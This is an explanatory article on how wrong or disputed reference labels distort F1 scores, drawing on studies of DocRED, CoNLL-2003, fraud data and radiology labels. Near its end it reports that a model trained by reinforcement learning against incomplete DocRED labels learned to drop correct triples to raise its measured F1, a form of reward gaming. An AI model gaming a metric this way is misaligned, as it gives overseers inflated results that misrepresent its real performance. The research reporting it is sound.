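# How errors and disagreement in reference labels distort F1 scores

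## What does an F1 score compare, and where do the gold labels come from?

The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a system finds the items it should find. Researchers use it to evaluate programs that sort documents into categories, pick out names in news stories, catch spam or detect online abuse. It compares the system's labels with reference labels, also called gold labels, that people (and lately other models) produced for the same items. Researchers normally treat gold labels as the right answers, so every mismatch counts against the system. But some gold labels are wrong or open to dispute, because annotators get tired, texts are ambiguous and guidelines don't foresee every case. The measured F1, calculated against the labels as they stand, can therefore differ from the true F1, which the same system would get against fully correct labels, if such labels exist.

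### Precision, recall and F1

Take a small invented case. A moderation team has 1,000 social media posts. The gold labels mark 50 of them as abusive, and a model flags 60. Setting the model's decisions against the gold labels gives four counts, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a textbook chapter, arrange in a "confusion matrix":

| | Gold label: abusive | Gold label: not abusive |
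|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 40 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
| Model does not flag it | 10 false negatives (FN) | 930 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of the model's flags that the gold labels support, TP / (TP + FP), here 40 of 60 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the gold-abusive posts that the model found, TP / (TP + FN), here 40 of 50 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

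F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / 110 = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, which stops a system from buying a good score with one of them alone. A model that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is about 0.53, while F1 is just under 0.10. (F1 belongs to a family, Fβ, in which a β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. At β = 1 they weigh the same.)

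The F1 formula doesn't include the 930 true negatives, which is the main reason for using F1 when positives are rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that always answers "not about pie" is right on 99.99% of the tweets but finds none of the ones the company wants, so its recall and F1 are both 0. Similarly, a moderation model that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95%, against 97% for the model in the table.

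The formula is also symmetric in false positives and false negatives. If the team scored the gold labels against the model's output instead, precision and recall would swap values and F1 would still be 0.73. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets one multi-class version of the score this way, as agreement between two annotators, one of them the classifier. So F1 measures how much two sets of labels overlap. Counting the 20 extra flags as the model's mistakes assumes that the gold labels are correct.

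With more than two classes, the results for each class have to be combined. Macro-averaging computes the score for each class and takes the mean, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one. Micro-averaging pools the counts first, so common classes dominate. Jurafsky and Martin give an invented example of 367 emails, most of them spam, in which precision is 0.42 for urgent mail, 0.52 for normal mail and 0.86 for spam. The macro-averaged precision is 0.60 and the micro-averaged precision is 0.73. When every item belongs to exactly one class, as here, micro F1 equals accuracy.

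"Macro F1" has two meanings. Some papers average the F1 scores of the classes; others average precision and recall over the classes and compute F1 from those averages. The two formulas give 0.614 and 0.616 on the email table, but Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and that the formulas can rank classifiers differently.

In other tasks, systems label stretches of text instead of whole documents. In named entity recognition, a system marks the names of people, places and organisations, and each marked stretch, or span, has a start, an end and usually a type. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, scored their benchmark of news text by exact match, so a predicted entity is correct only if it matches the gold entity exactly. Their sample sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for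 Baghdad", contains an organisation, a person and a place. If a system finds all three but marks "official Ekeus" as the person, the error counts as both a false positive (a span the gold does not contain) and a false negative (a gold span the system did not produce), and F1 on that sentence falls to 4/6, or 0.67.

### How people make a gold label

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviews the published advice on labelling data and compares it with the practices reported in 591 publications that introduced text datasets. The recommended process starts with written guidelines. For the abusive posts, these would have to settle whether quoting a slur in order to condemn it counts as abuse, among many similar questions. A pilot round shows where the guidelines fail. Annotators then label the posts in batches, and after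 a batch the organisers can check inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely the labels match when people label the same items independently. If agreement is poor, the organisers retrain the annotators or rewrite the guidelines and repeat the process. Some researchers also treat inter-annotator agreement as a limit on the score a model can reach.

Annotators will still differ on some posts, and the benchmark needs one label for each. An aggregation rule computes that label from the votes. The usual rule is majority vote, while probabilistic rules weight each annotator's votes by their estimated reliability. In adjudication, another person decides the disputed posts. (Klie and colleagues use "adjudication" more loosely, for all of these methods.) According to Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, large datasets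 mostly use majority vote, while smaller ones sometimes bring in an "expert", who is often one of the study's own authors.

Practice falls short of the advice. Klie and colleagues rated the quality management in 30% of the works they assessed as subpar. Few papers mentioned a pilot study or any training of annotators, and only three datasets reported a probabilistic rule. Some of these projects may have taken more care than they described, but a user of the benchmark can judge only from the description. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder cover the labelling of CoNLL-2003 in a few sentences. They report that people at the University of Antwerp tagged the text by hand, mostly under the conventions of an earlier series of competitions, with one extra category for names that fitted nowhere else.

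Prabhakaran and colleagues found that organisers most commonly release only the aggregated label, without the individual votes. Suppose three annotators judge each post, and one post gets three votes for "abusive" while another gets two. Majority vote gives both posts the same hard label. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) defines a soft label as the proportion of annotators who chose each class, which for "abusive" would be 1.0 for the first post and 0.67 for the second. Standard F1 uses the hard label, so a model that sides with the lone dissenter on the second post loses as much as one that misses the unanimous post, and nobody who has only the released file can tell which happened. Some datasets add the vote shares, some add each annotator's anonymous votes, and a few recent ones give information about the annotators. Some metrics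 score a model against the whole distribution of votes.

Annotators no longer have to be people. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for content analysis, eleven large language models label each item and a simple majority vote gives the reference label, with ties going to the label that comes first alphabetically. This is cheap, and voting removes mistakes that only one or two models make, but not a misreading that most of the eleven share. A high F1 against these labels shows that a model agrees with the other models, and how well the score also reflects accuracy depends on how often the majority is right.

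### Error, inconsistency and variation

A label error is a gold label that is wrong under the benchmark's own guidelines. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how one can arise in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence makes a second one true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, choosing more than one label if they wished and explaining each choice in one sentence. In one pair, the first sentence says that there was little effort to convert local people despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second says the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "false", but one also chose "true", explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, and the explanation looks as if it belongs to another pair. When the annotators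 judged all the labels again, a month or more later, all four rejected "true" for this pair, including the annotator who had chosen it. If that had been the only vote, it would have become the gold label.

An inconsistent label conflicts with how the benchmark labels the same kind of case elsewhere. *CONLL-2003 (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, notes that the CoNLL-2003 texts contain a very high proportion of city names that stand for sports teams. Suppose that "Chicago", meaning the team, is labelled "organisation" in one match report and "location" in another. If the guidelines cover the case, one of the labels is an error. If they do not, neither label is wrong on its own, but the two are inconsistent, and a model that consistently follows either convention will lose points on one of the reports. Klie and colleagues call this kind of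 consistency stability. They attribute its loss to carelessness, tiredness, guidelines that change midway, and annotators who improve with practice, so that their early labels no longer match their later ones.

Human label variation is disagreement that remains because more than one label is defensible. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term and gives the example of a short exchange in which somebody asks whether everything is ok and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent". Careful annotators could label that reply as either yes or no, and more training would not make them agree unless it told them which label to pick.

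Plank argues more broadly that such variation is often signal, and that treating it as noise has distorted how the field builds datasets and trains and scores models. Assuming a single correct label is reasonable for questions on which people nearly always agree, such as whether "learn" is a verb, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, and cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the inference data it examined. Plank therefore asks dataset makers to release annotators' votes along with the label, even if only for a small part of the data. Plank acknowledges that annotators also make mistakes, for instance through inattention, and leaves open how to tell a mistake from a hard case.

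Annotation errors are hard to tell from valid disagreement even when the original annotators can be consulted. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later withdrew it. By that rule, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained at least one error. When the other three annotators judged each label instead, and a majority was needed to uphold it, the figure rose to 51.6%. The two rules can also give different results for the same label. In one item, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second sentence false, then withdrew the label because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three thought the original label made sense, so it is an error under the first rule but valid under the second.

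The sample came from items on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, so these percentages are far higher than should be expected in an ordinary benchmark. The items averaged 1.76 different labels at the start, 1.50 after the annotators withdrew their own mistakes, and 1.28 after their colleagues' verdicts. The pattern that carries over to other benchmarks is that much of the apparent variation was error, though a good part remained after both checks.

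Klie and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that some texts have no single true label, but think it is often much easier to decide whether a given label is incorrect. That is clearly true of the Jesuit pair but not of the newspaper pair. For abusive posts, whether a label is wrong depends partly on what the labels are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) treats low agreement as a warning sign when the intended use is highly prescriptive, as it might be for a platform enforcing one fixed rule, and majority voting then makes sense. When the annotators are diverse and there is no such rule, the minority labels represent opposing views, and a vote should not override them.

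GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 texts that 82 annotators tagged with emotions, can be used as an example of both label errors and real disagreement. Klie and colleagues list it among the popular datasets with faulty labels, citing an estimate that up to 30% are wrong. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's votes with the majority and found that 27 of the 82 had very low agreement with it on "disgust" (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, below 0.3). They allow that some of these annotators may have been careless, in which case the labels should be corrected. But if a third of the annotators are disgusted by different things, a corrected label is only someone else's reading, and a model's F1 on "disgust" depends on whose reading became the gold label.

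## How does a wrong gold label change precision, recall and F1?

Label error is the easiest of these faults to quantify because each item is assumed to have one correct label, which the gold label sometimes doesn't match. Annotators can mark a truly positive item as negative, which leaves a positive missing from the gold labels, or mark a truly negative item as positive, which adds a spurious one.

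### A perfect model against faulty gold labels

Suppose a benchmark has P truly positive items, and its gold labels omit m of them and wrongly include s others. Now score a model that never makes a mistake. It flags exactly the P true positives, and P − m of those flags match the gold labels. The other m flags count as false positives. The model leaves the s spurious items alone, so they count as false negatives. Putting these counts into the formula for F1 gives

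measured F1 = 2(P − m) / (2(P − m) + m + s) = 2(P − m) / (2P − m + s)

F1 does not use true negatives, so the formula depends on the number of label errors relative to the number of positives, not on the total number of items. When m and s are equal, the formula simplifies to 1 − m/P. The table shows the scores of a perfect model on 1,000 items whose gold labels contain 14 missing and 14 spurious positives.

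| | 100 items truly positive | 500 items truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 86 | 486 |
| False positives | 14 | 14 |
| False negatives | 14 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Measured F1 | 0.86 | 0.972 |

If 28 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels (2.8%) are wrong, with half of the errors on positive items and half on negative ones, a perfect model scores an F1 of about 0.97 when 500 items are truly positive, 0.86 when 100 are, and 0.30 when only 20 are. An overall error rate is therefore of little use for judging an F1 score without the share of positives.

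Averaging over classes doesn't remove the problem. In the first column of the table, the F1 of the negative class is 0.984, because 14 errors in each direction have little effect among 900 items. Macro F1 is then 0.92, while micro F1 equals accuracy, at 0.972. A few label errors can change macro F1 more when it includes rarer classes.

Under exact-match scoring, a boundary error in the gold labels lowers F1 as much as one in a system's output. If an annotator had marked "official Ekeus" as the person in the CoNLL-2003 sample sentence, m and s would both be 1, and a system that marked all three entities correctly would get an F1 of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

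### Models that make mistakes of their own

A real model's mistakes combine with the errors in the gold labels. The combined effect is easy to calculate if the gold errors depend only on an item's true class, meaning that annotators are as likely to miss one true positive as another, and as likely to wrongly include one true negative as another. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) works out the effect on recall and precision under this assumption, and *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* (Ramola, Jain and Radivojac, 2019) extends it to F1.

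Take a model with a true recall of r and a true false-positive rate of f, which is the share of truly negative items that it wrongly flags. Let b be the share of gold positives that really are positive, and a the share of gold negatives that really are positive. (Perfect gold labels would have b = 1 and a = 0.) The gold positives are then a mixture. The model flags the genuine ones at rate r and the spurious ones at rate f, so its measured recall is

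r′ = b·r + (1 − b)·f

The same reasoning about the gold negatives gives the measured false-positive rate:

f′ = a·r + (1 − a)·f

F1 also depends on how many items are positive and how many the model flags. Write c for the share of all items that the gold labels mark as positive, p for the share that truly are, and q for the share that the model flags. Then

measured F1 = 2·c·r′ / (c + q)  and  true F1 = 2·p·r / (p + q)

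The model's output is the same in both cases, so q does not change.

Suppose a model finds 80% of the true positives and wrongly flags 2% of the true negatives. On the benchmark with 100 true positives, it makes 80 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, so its true F1 is 0.81. Of the 100 gold positives, 86 are genuine, so b is 0.86, r′ is 0.69 and the measured F1 is 0.70. On the benchmark with 500 true positives, the same recall and false-positive rate give a true F1 of 0.88 and a measured F1 of 0.86. In both cases, the label errors lower F1 by roughly the same proportion as they did for the perfect model.

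The equations also work backwards. Solving the first two for r gives

r = ((1 − a)·r′ − (1 − b)·f′) / (b − a)

and p equals c·b + (1 − c)·a, which is everything the true F1 needs. The difficulty is that a and b have to come from somewhere, usually from experts rechecking a sample of the labels, and a is hard to pin down when positives are rare. In the example a is about 1.6%, or 14 items in 900. If the experts' sample suggested 3% instead, the corrected F1 would come out at 0.86 and not 0.81.

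Ramola and colleagues tested how far apart true and measured F1 can be on an artificial problem where they knew every quantity. Positive items scored around 1 and negative items around −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the model flagged everything above a cutoff. Truly positive items made up 30% of the data, but the gold labels marked only 10% as positive, and a quarter of those labels were wrong. The best F1 that any cutoff could reach was 0.77 against the true labels and 0.30 against the gold labels.

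The best cutoff also moved, from 0.19 to 0.50. A team that tuned its model on the measured F1 would flag too few items, though the loss here is small (a true F1 of 0.75 instead of 0.77). The best cutoff stayed the same under both sets of labels for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predictions and labels). Ramola and colleagues proved that, when errors depend only on the true class, the measured value of either metric rises whenever its true value does. F1 has no such guarantee, so the model with the higher measured F1 may have the lower true F1.

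### Missing positives, spurious positives and the order of models

Label errors often run mostly in one direction. An experiment can show that a protein has some function, but a failed experiment doesn't show that it lacks the function, so databases of protein functions have many more missing entries than spurious ones. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) describes a different cause in fraud data. Undetected fraud stays labeled as legitimate, whereas wrongly accused customers complain and get the label corrected.

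When the only errors are randomly missing positives, b equals 1 and measured recall equals true recall, because the remaining gold positives are a fair sample of all the positives and the model finds the same share of them. Only precision falls, because a correct flag on a missing item counts as a false positive. If the gold labels lack a fifth of the true positives, measured precision is four fifths of true precision. *Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets* (2015) found that correcting the labels of a test set raised precision at every level of recall, because some predicted interactions that had been labeled negative turned out to be real.

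Tittelfitz measured the same kind of distortion in the false-positive rate, which came out as much as 190% too high on faulty validation data. Companies choose a fraud model's cutoff to keep false positives below some limit, so if the estimate is too high, they choose a stricter cutoff than they need and miss more fraud.

Spurious gold positives mainly lower recall, because a good model doesn't flag them and each one counts as a miss. Precision stays the same, or rises slightly if one of the model's wrong flags falls on a spurious positive. For the perfect model with 100 true positives, 14 missing positives alone would lower precision to 0.86 and F1 to 0.925, and 14 spurious positives alone would lower recall to 0.88 and F1 to 0.935. The two F1 scores are nearly the same, so you need precision and recall to tell which kind of error is present.

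Positives missing from the gold labels lower precision, so they penalize models more if they flag many items. This can rank two models in the wrong order even when the errors are unrelated to either model. In the next table, 100 items are truly positive, and the gold labels miss 20 of them at random.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 0 | 45 |
| True F1 | 0.750 | 0.766 |
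| Correct flags that still match the gold labels | 48 | 72 |
| Measured F1 | 0.686 | 0.670 |

F1 is twice the number of matching flags divided by the sum of the gold positives and the flags. Losing 20 gold positives cuts the numerator by a fifth for both models. It also cuts the denominator by 12.5% for A, from 160 to 140, but by only 8.5% for B, from 235 to 215, so A's F1 falls less. The models tie at 0.72 when 10 positives are missing, and A is ahead when more are missing. If the benchmark has 1,000 items, B has the higher balanced accuracy under both sets of labels, at 0.93 against 0.80 before the loss and 0.92 against 0.79 after it.

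A reversal like this needs two models that are close in F1 but flag very different numbers of items, and it may not be common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared models by accuracy and found that correcting the test labels left the benchmarks' conclusions largely unchanged.

### Errors that depend on the item

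In practice annotators miss the obscure positives rather than a random selection, and a model may find the same ones difficult. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how much we can know about true error rates if we know how many positives are missing but nothing about which ones. They studied the risk scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The available label is whether the police arrested the person again, so people who reoffend without being caught are missing positives.

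Limits can be derived for each error rate. True precision is lowest, and equal to measured precision, if the model flagged none of the positives missing from the gold labels. It is highest if the model flagged as many of them as possible. The same argument applies to F1. Suppose we know only the measured scores of models A and B and that 20 positives are missing. A's true F1 could be anything from 0.60 to 0.75, and B's anything from 0.61 to 0.78. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so we can't tell from the measured scores which model is better. The correction formulas give a single answer only because they assume that the errors are random within each class.

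Fogliato and colleagues applied their limits to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that journalists had found to produce more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones. They supposed that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants were rearrested, and that missed arrests explained the difference in rearrest rates. In most of their scenarios, the gaps in error rates between the groups would be larger than measured. They consider the most extreme cases unlikely, where the reoffenders who were not arrested all have the highest scores or all have the lowest, but the data alone cannot rule these cases out.

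### Errors that the model shares with the gold labels

Gold errors can also raise a model's score, if the model makes the same errors. In the earlier benchmark with 100 true positives, 14 missing and 14 spurious, suppose a model reproduces half of the gold errors and makes no others. It flags the 86 positives that the annotators got right, 7 of the 14 that they missed, and 7 of the 14 spurious ones, for a total of 100. Of these, 86 + 7 = 93 match the gold labels, which also contain 100 positives, so the measured F1 is 0.93.

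| Gold errors that the model reproduces | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Half | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| All | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The measured ranking is the reverse of the true one. Wrong labels do not always make a score wrong, however. The model in the middle row has a correct measured F1, but only because the points it loses for being right where the annotators were wrong equal the points it gains for repeating their mistakes.

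A model is likely to share errors with the gold labels when the training and test labels come from the same process, as when the same people label one dataset under the same guidelines and it is then split in two. The model cannot learn random slips, because nothing about an item predicts them, but it can learn consistent errors. If annotators always overlook a certain kind of positive, the model learns from the training data to reject that kind, and the test labels count those rejections as correct. The risk is similar when language models produce the gold labels used to evaluate a related model.

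Tittelfitz analysed an especially direct form of sharing, in which a team cleans the test labels with the model it is testing, relabelling as fraud any item to which the model gives a high score. Even if this gets the total number of fraud cases right and confuses only some individual ones, the estimated false-positive rate will be too low. Tittelfitz proved that it will be lower than under any other cleaning method that makes the same number of errors, and that the estimated recall will be correspondingly too high. Cleaning that looks accurate overall can therefore make the model look much better than it is. Tittelfitz's remedy is to train many small models on separate slices of the data and let them vote on which labels to change, so that the cleaning errors depend less on the score of the model under test.

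### DocRED

In the DocRED benchmark, shared errors outweighed everything else. DocRED tests document-level relation extraction, in which a system reads a whole text and lists the facts that connect the people, places and things in it. Each fact is a triple of two entities and a relation, such as a television series, "cast member" and an actor. DocRED contains 5,053 Wikipedia documents and 96 types of relation. A document has 19.5 entities on average, which makes about 360 pairs, too many for annotators to check one by one.

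Its creators therefore used a shortcut. Software proposed triples, mostly from the public database Wikidata, and annotators were meant to delete the wrong ones and add any that were missing. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) tested this method in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* by having two experts label 96 of the documents from scratch, at about half an hour per document. For these documents, the annotators had kept 1,167 proposed triples and added only 47, for a total of 1,214. The experts' version had 3,308, so nearly two thirds of the true triples were missing from the gold labels.

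Huang and colleagues then scored five DocRED-trained models against both versions of the 96 documents. Three of the models show the pattern.

| | DocRED labels: precision / recall / F1 | Labels from scratch: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 50.2 / 46.7 / 48.4 | 66.6 / 22.8 / 33.9 |
| ATLOP | 66.3 / 59.1 / 62.5 | 90.3 / 29.5 / 44.5 |
| DocuNet | 66.9 / 59.9 / 63.2 | 89.1 / 29.3 / 44.1 |

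Restoring the missing positives to the gold labels raised precision, as expected, but it also halved recall, which random omissions would have left unchanged. By a rough calculation from the published figures, ATLOP found 59% of the triples that DocRED contains and only about 12% of those it lacks. The correction for random errors therefore fails here. The DocRED labels hold 37% of the true triples, so the correction gives a true precision of 0.663 / 0.367, or 1.8, which is impossible.

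The experts' labels are not perfect either. Their independent versions agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 before they discussed their differences, and Huang and colleagues assumed that every triple already in DocRED was correct. That assumption does not explain the halved recall, because both versions contain the same DocRED triples.

The missing labels followed a pattern that models could learn. Wikidata has more entries on famous things, so the software proposed more triples about them. In an article on the actor Michael Imperioli, the labels record "cast member" for *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but omit it for the less famous *Detroit 1-8-7* and *Mad Dogs*, which the text mentions in much the same way. To find such omissions, annotators would have had to check every pair of entities, which the scheme was meant to avoid. They seem to have added a few easy triples and moved on, as more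 than 70% of their additions involved an entity that first appears in the first three sentences.

Models then learned from these omissions in training. The usual procedure treats every unlabeled pair as a negative example, so it penalizes a model for predicting true triples that the annotators missed. Models trained this way were almost twice as likely to find a triple with a popular relation as one with an unpopular relation. When Huang and colleagues limited the negative examples to triples that annotators had explicitly rejected, one of the models recovered more of the unpopular relations, which supports this explanation.

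### Re-DocRED and after

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) repaired the benchmark on a larger scale, re-annotating 4,053 documents to create Re-DocRED. The average number of triples per document in the tuning and test sets rose from 12.3 to 34.7. On the revised test set, a model trained on the original labels got a precision of 92.1, a recall of 32.1 and an F1 of 47.6, much like the scores in Huang and colleagues' smaller sample. Models trained and tested on the revised labels scored about 13 F1 points higher than models trained and tested on the original ones. So the missing triples inflated the scores of models that had learned to omit them, and also limited how high a model could score when training and test data were equally incomplete.

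Re-DocRED is incomplete too. Its new candidates came from relation-extraction models and were checked by people, so triples that both the models and the original annotators overlooked could still be missing. In *Re2-DocRED*, Heng, Tong and Wong (2026) added over 27% more triples to each part of the dataset, using rules about relations that come in pairs or occur together. They trained one version of a system called AutoRE on the Re-DocRED labels and another on the expanded labels, then tested both versions on both test sets. The version with the higher F1, calculated from their reported precision and recall, is different on each test set.

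| AutoRE's training labels | F1 on the Re-DocRED test | F1 on the expanded test |
|---|---|---|
| Re-DocRED | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Expanded | 48.7 | 58.0 |

Most of the change for the second model comes from precision, which was 47.5 on the older test and 65.9 on the expanded one. Many of its apparent false positives were correct triples missing from the older gold labels. But Heng and colleagues expanded the training and test labels with the same rules, so a model trained on the expanded labels has learned the conventions of the expanded test. Its lead there comes partly from greater completeness and partly from these shared conventions, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

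*When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026), the most recent work on these labels, reaches a similar result with large language models. Sun had GPT-5.2 extract triples from 998 DocRED documents using several methods, then scored the same output against both the DocRED and the Re-DocRED labels. Under DocRED, the best method was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. It scored 0.329, against 0.298 for a single pass and 0.294 for a method in which the model was told which logical rules its answer broke (for instance, if X is the spouse of Y, Y must be the spouse of X). Under Re-DocRED, the rule-based method came first with 0.296, followed by the single pass with 0.286 and Self-Refine with 0.272. Self-Refine's fall is clear, but the rule-based method's lead over the single pass is too small to pass Sun's threshold for statistical significance.

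Sun traced part of Self-Refine's gain under DocRED to deletions. While revising, the model removed 6,942 of its own triples. Only 14% of them were true according to DocRED, but 31% were true according to Re-DocRED, so scoring against the older labels rewarded the model for deleting correct triples. About half of the gain under DocRED came instead from the output containing fewer names that the scorer couldn't match to an entity. Re-DocRED also changed some of the entity annotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing triples.

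Sun also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with a reward that was mainly F1 against the DocRED labels. This raised its F1 on DocRED by 0.025. The model learned to give 18% fewer triples, and about a fifth of the ones it dropped were true relations missing from DocRED. Against the Re-DocRED labels, its F1 changed by −0.005, which is within chance.

Applying the logical rules to the gold labels can reveal some of these gaps before anyone trains a model. Sun did this and found that when a rule required a further triple, that triple was missing in 18% of cases in DocRED and 3% in Re-DocRED. But the check finds a small share of the gaps, because only 6.8% of the 22,754 triples that Re-DocRED adds to these documents follow from the rules. Sun recommends reporting such a check alongside F1 and releasing each system's predictions for every document, so that others can rescore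 them when the labels change.

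## How do annotator disagreement and the way it is resolved move the score?

The calculations so far assumed that every item has one correct label. When competent annotators disagree, the gold label depends on the rule used to combine their votes. Changing the rule can therefore change a model's F1 even when the votes and the model's output stay the same.

Suppose three annotators judge 1,000 posts. Forty posts get three votes for "abusive", 30 get two and 30 get one. A model flags 36 of the posts with three votes, 21 of those with two, 9 of those with one, and 4 of those with none.

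| A post is gold-abusive if marked by | Gold positives | Matching flags (of 70) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one annotator | 100 | 66 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| a majority | 70 | 57 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| all three | 40 | 36 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Each extra vote required for a positive label removes disputed posts from the gold positives. Precision falls because the model's flags on those posts become false positives, and recall rises because only the clear cases are left.

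*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows the fall in precision in real data. Five crowdworkers and GPT-4 marked which themes came up in each of 200 quotes from community conversations. The crowdworkers confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels when three of the five had to agree, 24% when four did and 8% when all five did.

Which rule suits a task depends on why the annotators differ. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays, and measured how well the panels' final labels agreed under three rules. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement.)

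| Finding | Majority vote | Any one reader | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Edema | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Radiologists overlook fractures but rarely dispute one that a colleague points out, so a single positive reading is usually worth keeping. With airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, they see the same shadow but disagree about what it is, so a single positive reading may be only one person's opinion. In one panel, discussion raised the number of positive X-rays by 8% to 66% for every finding except edema, for which the number fell by 6%. Majority vote would leave many of those extra positives out of the gold labels. Duggan and colleagues measured consistency, not F1, and two panels can agree on the same mistake.

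Changing the reference labels can move two metrics in opposite directions. In *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, CT scans were the main evidence for 618 abnormal cases. Three radiologists judged 405 of these visible on the X-ray and 227 clearly visible. The algorithm's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive above a random negative, was 0.77 against the CT-based labels, 0.84 against the visible cases and 0.87 against the clearly visible ones. But F1, by a rough calculation from the reported sensitivity and specificity, fell from about 0.30 for the visible cases to about 0.23 for the clearly visible ones. Clearly visible cases are easier to find but rarer, so false positives outnumber them by more.

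Some rules also combine the labels given to parts of an item. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators check each sentence of a model's answer against its source documents, and the whole answer takes the strictest label that any sentence received. This rule is standard for such benchmarks, but it makes long sound answers more likely to be mislabeled. If annotators wrongly fault 2% of sound sentences and these errors are independent, a sound answer has a 2% chance of getting the wrong gold label if it has one sentence and an 18% chance if it has ten. The benchmark's creators plan to release the sentence labels so that other researchers can try different rules.

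### Why span labels suffer most

Two annotators can agree that a text contains a name and still mark different spans for it. Exact-match scoring counts a misplaced boundary as two errors, as in the "official Ekeus" example, but a missed name as only one, so a system scores higher if it misses a name than if it gets one boundary wrong. If a system finds nine of ten gold spans exactly and misplaces a boundary of the tenth, its F1 is 18/20, or 0.90. If it proposes nothing for the tenth, its F1 is 18/19, or 0.947.

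Manning (2006), in the blog post *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, pointed out that exact-match F1 scoring can reward a system for leaving out a name it has detected. In the post's example, a system that knows a name is present but is less than 47% sure of its exact boundaries scores better, on average, by leaving it out.

Manning sorted a real system's output on part of CoNLL-2003 into 4,792 correct entities, 238 that were either missed or invented, and 649 that the system found but gave the wrong type, the wrong boundaries or both. If each of those 649 counts as one false positive and one false negative, F1 is about 0.86. If the system had left them all out, F1 would have been about 0.92. Only 102 of the 649 were pure boundary errors, while 472 had the right boundaries and the wrong type, but Manning noted that boundary errors are much more common in biology texts. Some scoring rules reduce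 the double penalty by giving partial credit for near-matches.

Often neither boundary is a mistake. Manning found that the gold labels of GENIA, a biology dataset, include the word "human" in the name of the interleukin-2 gene in one passage and leave it out in another. *MisSpans* (2026), a benchmark in which annotators mark the false parts of fake news stories, has the same problem on a larger scale. It reports much higher agreement when any overlap between two annotators' spans counts than when the spans must be identical, so the annotators mostly agree on which claims are false but not on where each one starts and ends. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), four annotators looked for unsupported claims in research papers. In one case, three highlighted the same two words, "multilingual BERT", and the fourth highlighted nothing.

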